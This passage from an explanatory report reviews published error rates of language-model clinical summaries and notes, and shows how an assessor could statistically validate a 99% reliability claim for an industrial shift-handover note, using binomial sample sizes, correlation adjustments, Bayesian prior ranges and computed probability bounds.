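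Medical searches gave a much worse result. *Does the Citation Matter?* (October 2026) examined 3,474 medical overviews containing 24,060 statements. Only about half of the statements could be scored, partly because a fifth were factual claims without a citation. A detector called HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the scorable statements. HallOumi was stricter than human coders, and correcting for its mistakes raised the figure to 56.7% (95% confidence interval: 45.3% to 68.6%). That leaves roughly 43% unsupported, about four times the share that Xu and colleagues found. Both the subject and the method may explain some of this gap. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview, while the medical study tested statements against the citations attached to them, so it could count a true statement as unsupported because the link was wrong, even if another cited page supported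 it.

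## What error rates have been found in clinical and other safety-relevant work?

The most direct evidence on safety-relevant restatements comes from medicine. Doctors have checked thousands of model-written sentences against consultations and hospital records, and have graded many of the errors by how badly they could hurt a patient. The error rates they found vary widely, partly because the studies did different things.

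### Eighteen ways to write a consultation note

Asgari and colleagues got their rates of 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions by pooling 18 experiments with 25 notes each. GPT-4 wrote the notes, nearly all of them from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, and each experiment used a different set-up. For each note, two doctors from a pool of 50 checked every sentence against the transcript, then searched the transcript for relevant facts the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was *major* if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, which is close to the definition of a material error.

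| | All | Major | Share that were major | Major errors per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 191 | 84 | 44% | 19 |
| Omitted transcript sentences | 1,712 | 286 | 17% | 64 |

In the study by Asgari and colleagues, omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations. A larger share of the hallucinations were major, so the researchers conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. This holds when comparing individual errors, but the average note had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A hospital that tracked only hallucinations would miss about three quarters of the major errors.

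The hallucinations fell into four types:

| Type | What the note does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | adds something that nobody mentioned | 82 (43%) |
| Negation | reverses a clinically relevant fact | 56 (29%) |
| Contextual | mixes up unrelated topics | 33 (17%) |
| Causality | gives a cause that nobody stated | 20 (10%) |

Negations worried the researchers most. They appeared mainly in the plan, the part of a note that tells colleagues and the patient what to do next. Someone who reads only the note can't tell that the doctor said the opposite, just as the incoming shift at the pump station can't tell that the word "not" is missing from the statement about P-205.

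The set-up made a very large difference. These are the counts for four of the experiments:

| Set-up | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured instructions | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| The same with stricter style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| List the facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Fixed output fields, final version | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The stricter rules told the model to include all important negations, preserve quantities and write "unknown" where the transcript gave no status. The experiment in which the model listed the facts first produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The extra step may have given the model another chance to lose or distort a fact.

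The 1.47% is therefore an average over good and bad designs, and it doesn't describe any system a hospital would use. The 18 experiments include one in which clinicians wrote the notes and one in which the model had to repair a deliberately faulty note.

Even the better designs fall far short of the pump station's target. The 25 notes contained two major hallucinations, so 4% or 8% of the notes had at least one, depending on whether both were in the same note. The researchers had refined their instructions on the same small set of transcripts, so results on new consultations could be worse. They all worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first set of instructions. But they used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model might do better.

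### Grading by likelihood and consequence

To assess risk from error counts, Asgari and colleagues adapted a method used to certify medical devices. They graded each kind of error by likelihood and consequence, then used a grid to combine the two grades into a risk level.

| Likelihood | Share of notes affected | Consequence | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | over 90% | Catastrophic | death or permanent disability of several patients |
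| High | 60% to 90% | Major | death or permanent disability of one patient |
| Medium | 10% to 60% | Considerable | severe injury to one patient, who should soon recover |
| Low | 1% to 10% | Significant | minor but lasting injury to one patient |
| Very low | under 1% | Minor | brief minor injury or upset to one patient |

The consequence scale is more detailed than the three severity grades on the pump station's coding sheet, and it accounts for how many people an error could affect. The likelihood scale is too coarse for rare errors. In an experiment with 25 notes, an error that occurs once has a rate of 4%, and an error that affects 5% of notes has a 28% chance of not appearing. A sample of 25 notes is therefore too small to show that the likelihood of an error is "very low", the grade the station's assessor would need.

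### Drafts in a working clinic

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined notes from real consultations, which include much that mock ones leave out. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. It drafted 7,545 notes in July and August 2024, and the physicians assessed 356 from their own consultations.

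| Problem | Notes affected | Notes where it was potentially serious |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |
| Any of these | 114 (32.0%) | 19 (5.3%) |

An "accidental inclusion" is something that people said but that the note misstates or attributes to the wrong person. For example, one draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Under the definition used for the handover note, accidental inclusions are also hallucinations because they contradict the source. When they are included, between 11.5% and 20.8% of the notes had a hallucination, depending on how many notes had both kinds.

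The potentially serious errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and a wrong statement that the patient should stay on the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

These rates could be too low, because the physicians had no recording to compare the draft with and could catch only errors that conflicted with their memory of the visit. They typically assessed a draft about four hours after the visit, and entering the assessment took a median of 38 seconds. The omission rate could also be too high, because the form asked whether the draft lacked anything the physician would have included, which is partly a matter of taste. The physicians were volunteers, and most assessed fewer than the 20 notes they were asked to assess.

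The 5.3% rate applies to drafts before anyone corrected them. The software's vendor supplied editing data for 960 drafts, and physicians had left 143 of them (14.9%) unchanged. Many of those 143 may have needed no correction. The study doesn't establish how many of the 19 potentially serious errors ended up in a patient's record.

### Summaries of long hospital records

Bodanki and colleagues (2026) evaluated IP Insights, a tool for summarizing hospital records from the medical-records company Epic, in a group of seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they collected 706 summaries and built an automatic detector that splits a summary into claims and checks each one. The detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims in the 671 summaries that they had not used to develop or test it.

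The headline figure of one in eight is the share of claims flagged as hallucinations, not the share of summaries containing one. A summary had about 60 claims, of which the detector flagged seven on average. Unless the flagged claims were heavily concentrated in a few summaries, most summaries had at least one.

Some flagged claims may have been correct. The researchers compared the detector with physicians on only five summaries, where the two agreed on 286 of 295 claims (96.95%). If the detector were wrong equally often elsewhere, the true rate would be about 8.7% if all its mistakes were false alarms and about 14.8% if all were missed errors. This range is uncertain because it relies on only five summaries.

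The tool also used an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. A summary can restate those notes perfectly and still leave out an allergy recorded in another note. That error comes from selecting notes rather than restating them, so an engineer would fix it in a different part of the system. The problem doesn't arise at the pump station, because the monitoring program passes on all ten facts.

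The tool's repeated summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Two different summaries can both be faithful if they select different facts, but a doctor who has checked one can't assume the next will contain the same information.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study of another Epic tool, built on the original GPT-4. Ten physicians wrote comments on 147 summaries of real patients' notes. They mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinated or wrong information five times. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits, mainly on how much text the tool could process. In one case, only two notes fitted.

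These are counts of complaints, not error rates, because nobody checked the summaries claim by claim. The physicians also had to mark each summary as positive or negative, and in their written comments they criticized some that they had marked positive. A hospital that collected only the marks would have missed those problems.

One of the five wrong summaries concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. In their discussion, Kahl and colleagues write that the summary replaced "moderate" with "severe", which could lead a doctor to treat the patient too aggressively. But they also quote a physician's comment that the cardiology note had "severe" and the summary had "moderate", an error that could delay treatment. The physician is more likely to be right, having compared the two texts, so the researchers probably swapped the two words in their discussion.

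Omissions were also the main weakness of AI-generated discharge summaries at a Dutch university hospital. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, 20 of the model's summaries (6.8%) scored no more than 2 out of 5 for completeness. Ten of these left out the clinical course (what had happened to the patient in hospital), and nine left out the management plan. The median score for correctness was a perfect 5.0 in every department, but a perfect median is compatible with many bad summaries, and scores in neurology ranged from 2.0 to 5.0.

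### Short texts and single values

The handover note is more like a medication list than a summary of a hospital stay, because it is short and every item in it matters. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a system that records simulated medication histories from video and sound. The system made errors in 46 of 2,160 data points (2.1%), of which 36 were incorrect content and 10 were omissions. It recorded the wrong date of birth for nine patients. It also entered "nil known" for a patient with a prawn allergy and recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg.

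At that rate per fact, and if errors are independent, only 81% of ten-fact handover notes would be error-free. The comparison is slightly unfair because the pump station's model receives clean text, while the medication system first had to interpret pictures and speech. Some of the medication system's errors may have come from that step.

Some models confuse left and right. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* studied reports on stroke operations in which a doctor removes a clot from a blocked artery in the brain. It found hallucination rates of 23% to 25% in four models. Naming the wrong side accounted for 44.7% of the hallucinations, and naming the wrong reopened artery accounted for another 30.7%. The paper suggests that models combine sides and arteries wrongly because the reports repeat these words many times. A record that lists both P-204 and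 P-205 several times could cause the same confusion.

Error rates can be much lower, at least in small samples. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 60 heart-scan reports for patients and found one hallucination. The model wrongly inferred from a problem with the heart's electrical conduction that the patient needed a pacemaker. Two clinicians gave the reports an average of 4.82 out of 5 for data accuracy but only 3.92 for their recommendations. As in HalluWorld, the model was better at reporting than at inferring. There may have been other errors, since an average of 4.82 means that some reports lost marks for accuracy.

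### Do people do better?

Whether a 5% error rate is alarming depends on how often people make the same errors. A fair comparison would give people and the model the same source and purpose, and have a neutral scorer check both. Published comparisons vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, compared two discharge summaries for each of 401 admissions to a neonatal intensive care unit in India. Clinicians had written one in their normal work, and a system using GPT-4o-mini wrote the other from the same records. Clinicians had also drawn up a list of 72 fields, such as the duration of antibiotic treatment, and a scorer checked both summaries against the full record on each field that applied.

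| Errors in 401 summaries | Model | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1,010 | 2,703 |
| Unsupported statements | 31 | 54 |
| Contradictions | 43 | 112 |

The model's summaries clearly covered more of the list, but they may not have been better summaries. Vital signs account for 1,032 of the clinicians' omissions, and a doctor may leave out a baby's range of heart rates because the next doctor doesn't need it. The clinicians also weren't writing with this list in mind, whereas the system had a separate instruction for each section of the summary.

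The scorer was also GPT-4o-mini, so it may favour text by the same model. The researchers also used the omissions it found to improve the system's instructions over 15 rounds, so some of the model's advantage probably comes from fitting the instructions to the scorer. That can't explain the whole advantage, because a single general instruction led to 5.1 omissions per patient in a side experiment, compared with 7.6 for the clinicians. However, the same scorer counted those omissions, so any bias towards its own model's text would affect these figures too.

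The paper reports hallucinations inconsistently. Its results give the model a score of 0.95 for avoiding them and the clinicians 0.78, but its discussion gives the model the lower score, 0.69 against 0.74, and offers an explanation for it. The published omission rate of 3.5 per 100 fields is also hard to use because it is based on all 28,872 possible fields, although the scorer could compare the two summaries on at most 3,142 of them for any one measure. The omission rate among fields that mattered for the patient is probably much higher.

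*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap in cancer research. The study used votes from five models to classify whether each claim in a summary had support in the original paper's title and abstract. The average hallucination rate was 9.6% for scientific summaries written by models and 40.6% for plain-language summaries written by people.

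Three features of the design make this a poor test of who is more faithful:

- The people and the models summarised different papers.
- The models' texts were for scientists and the people's were for the public, who need more explanation.
- The scorers saw only the abstract. A true statement from the body of the paper would count as a hallucination.

Stenzl and colleagues think the human writers' "hallucinations" are mostly added context. The BBC journalists' introductions that Maynez and colleagues studied also often contained such additions. The 40.6% rate is therefore weak evidence of human carelessness, but it does suggest that text for readers who want explanations will contain additions, whether a person or a model writes it. All five models on the voting panel had also written some of the summaries. Human experts who checked a sample of the claims agreed fairly well with the panel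 (kappa 0.67) but less with each other (0.43).

Asgari and colleagues' experiment with clinician-written notes is closer to a fair test because it used the same framework to find errors in the clinicians' and the model's notes. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. With so few notes, a slight difference could be due to chance, and the clinicians were part of the company's own team. Asgari and colleagues claim that their best set-ups make fewer errors than people, but they base this on a comparison with an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. That study used different reviewers, who may have been stricter or more lenient.

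Physicians' ratings favored notes by physicians in one study and summaries by a model in another. In the emergency handoff study by Hartman and colleagues, physicians' notes got full marks for correctness in 91% of ratings and the model's in 65%. In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, reviewers who did not know who wrote each summary gave the model's one-line summaries 4.18 for accuracy and the physicians' 3.40. They preferred the model's summary in 50.5% of cases and the physician's in 38.4%. The models and tasks differed, so both results may be right. Neither result can be converted into the probability of a dangerous error.

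People can also be worse at noticing errors in a model's text than in a colleague's. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot with 100 admissions. Junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors who later reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. A small amount of editing is therefore weak evidence that a draft was right. Human reviewers can also be wrong. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* reports that a model and manual reviewers agreed in 90% of cases when extracting data for hospital quality reports. The reviewers were at fault in 4 out of 10 disagreements.

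At the pump station, comparing the model with the operators would show whether it makes handovers worse than they were. The assessor could have operators write notes from 200 of the test records, then have scorers apply the same coding sheet to the operators' and the model's notes without knowing who wrote which. The model could make fewer errors than the operators and still miss the 1% target.

### Why the rates run from about 1% to over 60%

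The studies above cover much of the range of published rates that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites, and a table of their methods helps to explain it:

| Study | Unit | Errors counted | Scorer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | sentence | hallucinations | two doctors with the transcript | 1.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | report | hallucinations | two clinicians | 1.7% |
| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes* | data point | wrong or missing values | comparison with a human record | 2.1% |
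| *Quality of Clinical Notes* | note | hallucinations | the treating physician, from memory | 11.5% |
| Bodanki and colleagues | claim | flagged claims | automatic detector | 11.8% |
| Stenzl and colleagues, human texts | claim | content not in the abstract | five models | 40.6% |

The last two figures from hospitals are almost equal, but the 11.5% is a share of notes and the 11.8% is a share of claims. The physician noticed no hallucination in almost nine notes out of ten. At the claim-level rate, a summary with 60 claims would have about seven that the detector rejected.

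Much of the range in error rates can appear within a single study, depending on whether errors are counted per sentence or per document. In the experiments by Asgari and colleagues, 1.47% of sentences contained a hallucination and 0.65% contained a major one. If every hallucination had been in a different note, 42% of the notes would have contained one. Longer texts raise the rate per document further. MDedge, a news service for doctors, reports that in a study by the clinical AI company Mendel, almost every summary of patient records by GPT-4o and Llama 3 contained at least one hallucination.

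Studies also define errors differently. According to *Beyond human ears*, a review of software that drafts notes from consultations, some count only factual inaccuracies, while others include omissions and clinical inconsistencies. Depending on the definition, the same forms for the 356 notes from California could give an error rate of 5.3%, 11.5% or 32%.

Newer models do not consistently have lower error rates in the table. The lowest rate comes from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and one of the higher rates comes from a hospital tool evaluated in 2026. GPT-4 worked from a short transcript of one conversation, and doctors checked whole sentences, while the hospital tool had to select from a long record, and a program checked every claim. Both systems would have to be run on the same records to tell how much of the difference is due to the models.

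An assessor can't simply copy the error rate from the study with the most suitable design. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries. Only two of those studies tested the model on data from an outside institution, and only one analysed the risk to patients.

### Applying the results outside medicine

Industrial monitoring is a closer match to the handover note. Klymenko read 50 explanations for plant operators, and the results imply an error rate of 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 19%. The whole interval is above the assessor's 1%, although some of the errors may not have been material.

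Clinical error rates can help assessors in aviation, nuclear operation, emergency communication or policing decide what to look for, as long as the tasks are similar enough. They can't replace measurements made in those fields.

| Task | Similar clinical task | Errors to look for | Important difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police report drafted from a body-camera recording | note drafted from a consultation | words attributed to the wrong person | the officer may have to defend the report in court |
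| Summary of an aircraft's maintenance history | summary of a hospital record | relevant entries that the tool never read | part numbers and limits suit exact matching |
| Emergency message to the public | heart-scan report for patients | advice that the model inferred | thousands of people may act before anyone corrects it |
| Shift handover in a nuclear control room | medication history | wrong values, wrong equipment | most facts are already in structured records |

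Asgari and colleagues' method would transfer to police reports more easily than their results would. A police force could have two officers check each draft against the recording for unsupported statements and omissions, with a third to settle disagreements, and count as major any error that could change a charging decision. The test would need far more than 25 reports, and they should come from real incidents, including noisy ones with several people talking at once.

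## How would an assumed reliability rate be validated?

The assessor has assumed that 99% of handover notes contain no material error. A useful test of this assumption is one that a worse model would probably fail. Suppose the true error rate is exactly 1%, and the assessor draws test notes at random from the station's operational profile. If errors are independent, the chance that *n* notes in a row are all correct is *0.99^n*. For 100 notes this is 37%, so a clean run of 100 proves very little. Bringing the chance down to 5% takes

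*n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1*

notes, or 299 after rounding up. If all 299 are correct, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the model is good enough. It means that a model with an error rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most 5% of the time.

For a 99.9% claim, the formula gives 2,995 notes. Dividing 3 by the highest acceptable error rate gives almost the same answers, 300 notes for a 99% claim and 3,000 for a 99.9% claim.

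If the assessor finds one error, the test has to be longer, because it must now be unlikely that a model with a 1% error rate makes one error *or* none:

*0.99^n + n · 0.01 · 0.99^(n−1) ≤ 0.05*

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 473. Further errors add to the number in the same way:

| Material errors found | Notes needed to support 99% | Notes needed to support 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
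| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 |

The station's log has 3,285 records, so the assessor could establish 99.9% reliability from it only if the model made no errors. The table also assumes that scorers catch every faulty note. If they catch only 80%, establishing 99% reliability requires 373 notes with no errors found, instead of 299.

The assessor has to choose a row before testing starts. Suppose the assessor instead tests 299 notes, finds one error, and continues to 473, passing the model if there are no more errors. This gives the model a second chance to pass. Under this procedure, a model with a 1% error rate would pass 7.6% of the time, so the confidence would be about 92%, not 95%.

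The shortest test also fails many good models. With 1,000 notes, the assessor can allow up to four errors and still support the 99% claim, which makes the result depend less on luck:

| True error rate | Chance of passing with 299 notes and no errors | Chance of passing with 1,000 notes and up to four errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | over 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 44% |
| 1% | 5% | 3% |

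A model with half the permitted error rate would still fail the longer test more than half the time. To pass reliably, a model needs an error rate several times lower than the permitted one.

### The average and its upper limit

The *exact binomial interval*, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, reflects how many notes an error rate is based on, which the average alone does not. Its one-sided upper limit is the error rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer. The sample sizes above come from the same calculation.

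| Errors | Average | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 1 of 100 | 1% | 4.7% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 1.7% |
| 100 of 10,000 | 1% | 1.2% |

The first row has the best average but the worst upper limit. The more familiar method, adding and subtracting a multiple of the standard error, fails here because the standard error is zero when there are no errors, which makes the 50 notes seem to prove the model perfect.

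Zhao gives an example of a decision based on the upper limit. A customer-support service must have a serious failure rate below 2.5%, and the estimated rate in a test is 1.8%, with an upper limit of 2.9%. Because the upper limit is above 2.5%, the evidence doesn't support accepting the service, although it doesn't prove that the true rate is too high either.

The pump station's 1,000-note plan leads to the same problem. It tested difficult shifts more often than they occur, so the binomial formulas don't apply to the total. In the example with 8, 3, 1 and 1 material errors in the four rows, the estimated rate in use was about 0.7%. If row *i* makes up a share *Wᵢ* of all shifts and has an error rate of *pᵢ* in *nᵢ* test notes, the variance of this estimate is approximately

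*Σ Wᵢ² · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ*

The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.22 percentage points. Adding 1.645 times this to the estimate gives an upper limit of about 1.1%, so the assessor can't claim 99% reliability. Getting the limit below 1% would take about twice as many notes in every row, but the first row has only 31 unused records. The 1.1% is also rough, because the approximation used to calculate it works poorly with so few errors. A row with no errors would add nothing to the calculated variance, so it would need its own exact limit.

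### Ten facts in one note are not ten trials

Suppose the model writes 300 notes with ten facts each, and all 3,000 facts are correct. If each fact were an independent trial, the upper limit on the error rate per fact would be 0.1%. But facts in the same note tend to go wrong together, as when a model confuses P-204 with P-205. The *within-note correlation* *ρ* measures this tendency. It is 0 if an error in one fact makes an error in another no more likely, and 1 if the facts in a note are always all right or all wrong. With *m* facts per note, *N* facts carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

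*N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)*

With a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 3,000 facts are equivalent to about 810 independent facts. The upper limit per fact rises from 0.1% to 0.37%. With a correlation of 1, the 3,000 facts would be equivalent to only 300.

The assessor can avoid this problem by counting whole notes instead of individual facts. Three hundred notes without an error support an upper limit of 1% on the error rate per note, however strongly the facts within each note are related. Counting facts gives a weaker limit per note, because an upper limit of 0.37% per fact only guarantees that fewer than 3.7% of ten-fact notes contain an error.

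Notes can also be related to each other. If 300 notes describe 100 incidents that each lasted three shifts, and the correlation between notes on the same incident is 0.5, the divisor is 2. The 300 notes then count as only 150 independent notes, and an error-free result supports a claim of only 98% reliability. An assessor who doesn't know the correlation can conservatively count each incident as one trial, which supports a claim of 97%.

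When a test does contain errors, *clustered standard errors* remove the need to guess the correlation. The assessor adds up the errors in each incident and bases the margin on how much those totals vary. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe an Anthropic report that recommends this method for related test questions.

### Running the same record again

A model given the same record twice can write a correct note the first time and a wrong one the second. This variation depends partly on *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most probable token, but in practice its output can still vary.

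In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran safety-related prompts 100 times each on Gemma 3n, a small model. The model still gave an unsafe or otherwise unacceptable response 5.5% of the time at temperature zero, compared with 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

Broadwater then gave four models about 225 other prompts. In three runs per prompt at temperature zero, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures. With up to 100 runs, some of these prompts occasionally produced failures, and models with similar scores in the short test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. The estimates for most prompts settled only after 20 to 50 runs.

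A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three runs in a row, but less than a 1% chance of passing 100. Three runs per prompt are therefore too few to tell which prompts are unreliable, but they don't bias the average failure rate. Even a single run on each of many randomly chosen prompts gives an average that is too high about as often as it is too low, so Broadwater goes too far in concluding that shallow tests systematically underestimate risk.

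In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested models with both repeated and reworded prompts. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related prompts, such as the same puzzle with different names or clause order. They ran each prompt six times and calculated the probability that a model would give sixteen correct answers, four to each prompt in a group. The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure.

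| Model | One answer correct | Four answers to one prompt correct | All sixteen correct | All sixteen, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last column raises the single-answer rate to the sixteenth power. The measured results are much better because a model often fails the same prompt every time, so its errors affect fewer groups. GPT-6.2 Astra's score barely drops from one answer to four, so repeating a prompt revealed little that the first run had not.

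Rewording the prompts revealed more. Among the top twelve models, failure on one prompt only weakly predicted failure on the others in its group (correlation 0.09 to 0.20). Four related prompts gave about as much information as 2.5 to 3.1 unrelated ones, by the formula used for facts in a note. In most groups with any failure, the model failed on just one of the four prompts.

These percentages don't apply to handover notes. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Their scores also count refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's result by 4.4 points. But the pattern supports the sampling plan of testing 1,000 different records once each and using repeated runs only for the fault-finding set.

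The station's program always writes its records in the same format, so rewording matters less there than in a service where people type their own requests. If the order of the fields can vary, the test should include each order as often as it occurs in use. Zhao warns against counting this variation again if the test records already contain it.

### HIP-LLM and ranges of prior belief

Assessors usually have an opinion about a model before they test it. *Bayesian* methods combine this opinion, called a *prior*, with the test results. Reasonable people can start with different priors, so HIP-LLM, the method by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, uses a range of priors and reports the range of conclusions.

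The method first defines reliability as the probability that the model completes the next *n* tasks without a failure. If each task succeeds with probability *θ*, independently of the others, this is *θ^n*. A model that gets 99% of notes right has a 40% chance of getting through the 90 notes of a month without an error. The calculation then has five steps:

1. Divide the tasks into *domains* and *subdomains*. The researchers used two domains, coding and reasoning, with two test sets in each.
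2. Choose a range of priors for each domain. An assessor might expect 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks to succeed and treat this opinion as worth 30 to 100 test results.
3. Update every prior in the range with the test results. Subdomains in the same domain share information, so one with few results borrows from its neighbour. Results in one domain don't affect the other.
4. Weight the subdomains and domains by how often the user needs them, and add them up.
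5. Report the lowest and highest results that any of the priors gives, for the next task or for the next *n*.

A simplified version with a single domain shows how the range behaves. Suppose one engineer at the pump station believes the error rate is 1%, another believes it is 5%, and both treat their belief as worth 100 notes. This is like starting with one error in 100 notes or with five. The estimates after an error-free test are:

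| Error-free test notes | Optimist's estimate | Sceptic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% |
| 300 | 1 in 400 (0.25%) | 5 in 400 (1.25%) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,100 (0.09%) | 5 in 1,100 (0.45%) |

After 300 notes, the two engineers still disagree about whether the model seems to meet the target. After 1,000, both engineers' estimates are below 1%. Each estimate is an average over the values that engineer now considers possible, and a strict assessor would also want an upper limit.

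The weights in step 4 can matter more than the priors. If the harder of the two reasoning tests makes up 90% of the reasoning tasks instead of 10%, GPT-4o's expected success rate falls from about 87% to 59%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's falls only from about 89% to 85%.

In at least one comparison on simulated data, HIP-LLM was no more accurate than simpler methods. The true success rate was 58.6%, and the researchers took the usage mix from the sizes of the test sets, which did not match real use in the simulation. HIP-LLM's central estimates ran from 57.1% to 57.5%, and a basic Bayesian calculation with no prior opinion gave 57.3%. HIP-LLM's advantage is that it shows how much a conclusion depends on the prior. The range of priors must be chosen carefully. The researchers translate "80% to 90%" into ranges for two parameters, but if both vary freely, the expected success rate can be as low as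 67%.

At the pump station, the four rows of the sampling plan could serve as subdomains. Records with several alarms are scarce, so the estimate for them would also draw on data from the other rows, which could hide a weakness specific to them. The method also assumes that the scorer's verdicts are correct.

### BEAVER's computed bounds

Every method so far estimates an error rate by counting errors in a sample of notes. In principle, a program can instead calculate the probability of an error directly from the model's token probabilities. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do this for one input at a time:

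1. Start with the empty text. The probability of a correct output could be anything from 0 to 1.
2. Take the most probable text that the program has not yet dealt with.
3. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add each continuation to the list.
4. If it is finished, check it with a fixed rule and record whether it passes.
5. Repeat until only very improbable texts remain or the computing budget runs out.

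The lower bound is the total probability of the finished texts that passed, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that failed. Suppose the model has to fill in the discharge pressure, and the program finds "8.6 bar" with probability 0.93, "8.60 bar" with 0.03 and "6.8 bar" with 0.01. The first two pass and the third fails. The remaining 0.03 is unexplored, so the probability of a correct value is between 0.96 and 0.99. These bounds are certain for that model and that record, with no sampling error.

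Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on leaking private email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text, with 300 prompts for each task. They called a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response was below 90%. On toxicity, their method, BEAVER, identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that sampled responses and added up their probabilities, and needed fewer runs of the model.

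The researchers also combined BEAVER's bounds with an exact binomial interval. They drew the 300 prompts at random from a larger collection of adversarial ones, counted how many BEAVER had classed as risky, and calculated an interval for the share of risky prompts in the whole collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts designed to extract email addresses were risky for every model. An assessor could do the same with station records.

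The bounds are far too wide to support a 99% claim. For Qwen3-4B, the average bounds on the probability of a non-toxic response were 68% and 91%. The tests also limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens, because the number of possible texts grows rapidly with length. The example handover note, at 39 words, exceeds that limit. BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, so it cannot be used with most models that companies offer only as an online service. Its results also apply only at temperature 1.

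It might still suit a different design, in which a program writes the fixed wording of the note and an open model fills in a few short fields. But such a program can usually copy the values too, which makes the model unnecessary.

### Very low error rates

Testing becomes impractical as the claimed reliability rate rises. Supporting a rate of 99.99% takes 29,956 error-free notes, more than 27 years of records at the pump station. Checking them at five minutes each would take a person about 2,500 hours.

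Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made the classic argument about this limit. They considered software that has run for a time *t₀* without failing. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, they calculate the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing as

*t₀ / (t₀ + t)*

When *t* equals *t₀*, this probability is one half. A system that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000. Likewise, after 1,000 correct handover notes, there is about an even chance that the next 1,000 will all be correct.

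Aircraft makers had to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. To justify expecting a billion hours without failure from testing alone, engineers would have to test for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

A strong prior can make up for limited testing, but then the conclusion comes mostly from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who tests software for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it will typically run for a million hours without failing must almost believe this before testing starts. A good record with earlier projects doesn't justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, their formula gives a probability of only 11/12, or 92%, that it will succeed again.

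Finding and fixing errors also brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up first. By the 40th failure in one control system, engineers had tested for 22 times the average time between failures achieved at that point. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70.

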